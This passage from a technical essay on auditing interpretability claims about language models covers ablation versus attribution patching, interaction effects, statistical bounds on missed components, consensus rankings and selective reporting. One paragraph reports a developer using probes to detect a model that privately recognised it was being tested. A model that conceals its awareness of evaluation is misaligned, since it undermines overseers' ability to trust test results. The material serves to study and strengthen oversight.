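The finding that component A matters is still supported, because A has a large effect whether the auditor removes it or restores it. Attribution patching underestimates that effect at 0.30, but the auditor doesn't need this estimate when the exact ablation is available.

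For D, mean ablation gives 0.20 and attribution patching gives 0.02. Both methods use the same replacement, prompts and metric, so the tenfold difference is approximation error. The auditor should discard the 0.02 estimate and report 0.20. If the auditor had used attribution patching to shortlist three components, D would not have been on the list and the auditor would not have measured its effect.

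B and C look unimportant under ablation but have the two highest denoising scores. This suggests that each can do the job when the other is missing, although the two methods also use different replacement values. To test for substitution, the auditor removes both at once with the same mean ablation. The metric falls by 0.70, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for the separate removals, so the interaction is

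$$I(B,C) = 0.70 - 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.61$$

B and C are therefore substitutes, and the audit should report them as a pair. Removing A causes a drop of 0.50, and removing the pair causes a drop of 0.70. These add up to 1.20, which is more than the whole gap, so the audit should not present them as percentages of a total.

E scores low on everything, but its effect may not be zero. Suppose the auditor used 400 prompt pairs and each component's effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 across them. The standard error of each score is then 0.2/√400 = 0.01, and a one-sided 95% upper bound for E is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.01, or about 0.036. The auditor can report that removing E alone lowers performance by less than 0.04 on average.

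With the same standard error, A and D would take the top two places in the mean ablation ranking in practically every resample. If the errors are independent, B would come third in about three-quarters of resamples and C in most of the rest. An audit that reported a single top three would make the gap between B and C look more meaningful than it is.

### "This part matters" and "nothing else matters"

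To show that A matters, an audit needs to run each prompt twice, once with A and once without it, on enough prompts that the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. A size-matched null can help show that the damage comes from what A computes. The finding about A still stands if someone later finds another important component.

The claim that nothing else matters covers every other component and every combination of them, so a single counterexample refutes it. To rule out E as a backup, the auditor would have to measure its effect in all 16 combinations of the other four components being intact or ablated. Testing each combination with and without E takes 32 runs per prompt, and each further component doubles that number.

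A random check of low-ranked components can support a weaker claim. If the auditor ablates 60 of them at random and none has an effect above a chosen threshold, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the low-ranked components have an effect that large, because $0.95^{60}$ is about 0.05. But 5% of 10,000 neurons is 500, and an auditor may care about any one of them.

Rare prompts cause a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues note that some components have a real and significant effect on only one prompt in a set, such as one containing a particular name, so their average effect is small. A component that changes the metric by 0.8 on 1% of prompts, and not at all on the rest, has an average effect of 0.008. Even checking each prompt separately takes about 300 prompts with no such case to show, with 95% confidence, that these cases make up less than 1% of the distribution.

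Many safety claims have this harder form. For example, a developer who plans to stop a dangerous behaviour by deleting a component is relying on the rest of the model not to produce it without that component. In the five-component case, B can restore more of the behaviour than any other component, but deleting B would reduce the behaviour by only 0.05.

### Putting a bound on what a shortlist missed

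Kramár and colleagues designed a test for important components that AtP\* scored too low. It takes random subsets of the components left off the shortlist and works as follows:

1. Include each remaining component in a subset with probability $p$, choose a random prompt pair, and patch the whole subset at once.
2. Repeat this many times, recording the change in the metric each time.
3. For each component, subtract the average change in runs without it from the average change in runs with it.
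4. Find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out for every remaining component.

If the effects of components add up, the other components in the subsets cancel out on average, and the difference in step 3 estimates the component's own effect. Let $\bar e_+$ and $\bar e_-$ be the average changes with and without component $c$, $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of runs. The upper bound for one component is

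$$\theta_c = |\bar e_+ - \bar e_-| + t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}}$$

where $t$ depends on the confidence level and is about 1.65 for 95%. This comes from Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages whose variances may differ. The bound for the whole group is the largest $\theta_c$.

Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and the auditor patches 20,000 subsets. A typical component appears in 200 of them. If the average change is 0.11 for subsets that include the component and 0.10 for those that don't, and both standard deviations are 0.08, the standard error of the difference is 0.0057. The bound for this component is 0.01 + 1.65 × 0.0057, or about 0.019. The same 20,000 runs also give a bound for every other component, so the method can cover far more components than an auditor could patch individually.

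The confidence level doesn't need a correction for the number of components. If any component has an effect above the bound, the test can clear the group only by wrongly clearing that component, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Kramár and colleagues tested the bound on components outside the top 1,024. In one case, the test detected the largest missed component fairly early. In another, no large component had been missed, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The test also takes relatively little compute over many prompt pairs, because each run can use a new pair.

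The result depends on several assumptions. The averages must be roughly normally distributed, unbiased and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true of their data, but suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable if the auditor can afford it. The more serious assumption is that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar e_+ - \bar e_-] = I(c) + p\sum_{j \ne c} I(c,j)$$

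where $I(c)$ is the component's own effect and $I(c,j)$ its interaction with component $j$. A small $p$ keeps this bias low, but the sum may include thousands of components. If a component has an effect of 0.10 and an interaction of −0.0005 with each of 10,000 others, then $p = 0.01$ gives an expected estimate of only 0.05. The bound could then be too low.

Even a correct bound covers only the effects of single components. If B and C had both been left off the shortlist, the expected estimate for B with $p = 0.01$ would be 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.61 = 0.056. The test would correctly show that B has a small effect by itself, but not that removing B and C together has an effect of 0.70. With $p = 0.5$, the estimate would rise to 0.355, because half of the subsets containing B would also contain C. The auditor might then notice the redundancy, but the estimate would no longer measure B's separate effect.

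### The audit statement

With the figures above, the auditor could write the following:

> We tested one version of the model on 400 prompt pairs. All effects are shares of the gap in the metric between clean and corrupted prompts, and removal means replacing a component's output with its mean. Removing A lowers the metric by 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.52), and restoring A alone recovers 0.45. Removing D lowers it by 0.20 (0.18 to 0.22), which contradicts a gradient method's estimate of 0.02. B and C can substitute for each other. Removing B lowers the metric by 0.05 and removing C lowers it by 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.70, so neither should be judged unimportant from its separate score. Removing E alone lowers the metric by less than 0.04 on average (95% confidence), but we did not test whether E can replace other components or matters on rare prompts. The five components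 may not account for the whole behaviour.

The statement contains no overall ranking because the audit does not need one. It also makes no claim about what any component computes. Ablation and denoising can't establish that, as shown by the heads that passed those tests but failed to transfer an operation. A reader who wants to delete a component can use the removal figures, and one who wants to know what could restore the behaviour can use the denoising scores.

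### Averaging the rankings

An auditor might prefer to combine the three methods into one consensus ranking. Averaging helps when methods estimate the same quantity and make independent errors, because the errors partly cancel. One entry in the BlackboxNLP competition averaged the scores of four methods and improved results on one of the benchmark's two measures.

In the five-component case, averaging hides the information that the auditor needs:

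| Component | Average rank, all three methods | Average rank, without attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 2 |
| B | 2.33 | 2 |
| C | 2.67 | 3 |
| D | 3.33 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

The consensus ranking from all three methods puts D fourth. An engineer who used it to choose two components to delete would pick D and E, but deleting D worsens performance by 0.20, while deleting B instead would worsen it by 0.05. Without attribution patching, A ties with B and C ties with D, so the consensus order depends on a method whose estimate for D is known to be wrong.

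It is also unclear what the average estimates, because no experiment on the model measures the mean of an ablation rank and a denoising rank. Elangovan and Ting object to combining explanations because it treats dependence on the method as something to remove, when users need to know about it before they rely on a model. Averaging is reasonable for repeated estimates of one quantity, but an auditor who can measure that quantity exactly doesn't need to average.

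### Agreement between related methods

Adding methods does not help much if they all make the same mistake. If a component is saturated, every method that relies on its local gradient will underestimate its effect. A majority vote would then favor three such methods over one exact ablation, even though the ablation is right. An auditor should therefore give more weight to an exact test than to any number of estimates of the same effect.

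Agreement is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses. If two methods each give a false alarm on 5% of cases, both will give one on 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they always make the same errors. Two of the three methods in *XALIGN* are different ways of computing Shapley values, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and the third.

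Anthropic relied on agreement between two tools when it looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. One was a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts about being tested from similar prompts. The other was a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the descriptions, but had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged.

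That is reasonable as long as the overlap is larger than expected by chance. The examples in the system card were among the top 5% of probe scores. If the two tools were unrelated, about 5 of every 100 transcripts flagged by the descriptions would still fall in that top 5%. The number of joint flags is therefore more useful when reported with the number expected by chance.

### The cost of more tests

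Exact tests also take more compute. For a model with 156 components, mean ablation takes about 40 times as much as attribution patching, and testing every pair of components on 200 prompts would take about 2.4 million more forward passes.

The auditor can avoid most of that extra compute by using the disagreement to choose which groups to test. In the five-component case, only B and C combine a low ablation score with a high denoising score, so the auditor runs one joint ablation instead of ten. This will miss some interactions, since backup heads don't always have high denoising scores, but it tests the most likely candidates.

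How much testing is worthwhile depends on the claim. Kramár and colleagues suggest that researchers who aren't worried about missing components can skip the subset test, and that those who aren't worried about false positives either may sometimes skip exact patching too. An auditor who claims only that A matters can skip the subset test but still needs the exact ablation. An auditor who claims that the shortlist is complete needs at least the subset test, and should make a weaker claim if they can't run it.

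### Selective reporting

A developer who is free to choose the method can often find one that supports the conclusion they prefer. In the five-component case, they could cite a real attribution patching score to claim that D is negligible, or a real mean ablation score to claim the same about B. Elangovan and Ting describe the same risk in medical imaging, where a developer could report InceptionV3's stability under LayerCAM and leave out its lower stability under Grad-CAM++.

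The more methods an auditor runs, the greater the chance that at least one scores an important component as negligible. If each of five methods independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Recommending that auditors run several methods could therefore make audits more likely to miss important components if auditors may choose which result to report.

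The auditor should choose the methods and list them before anyone sees the scores. The list should specify the prompts, the metric, the replacement values, the direction of patching, the cut-off and which measurement decides each claim. The auditor then reports every result on the list, including the unfavourable ones. Better methods can be added later if they are marked as additions.

Fixing the list of methods in advance does not ensure that the list is good. A developer may have run the methods privately before proposing them, or may choose five that share a weakness. An outside auditor can reduce the first risk by choosing the prompts and methods independently. Matching each method to the claim's estimand reduces the second. For example, a developer who claims that a model does not need a component must then remove that component and report what happens.
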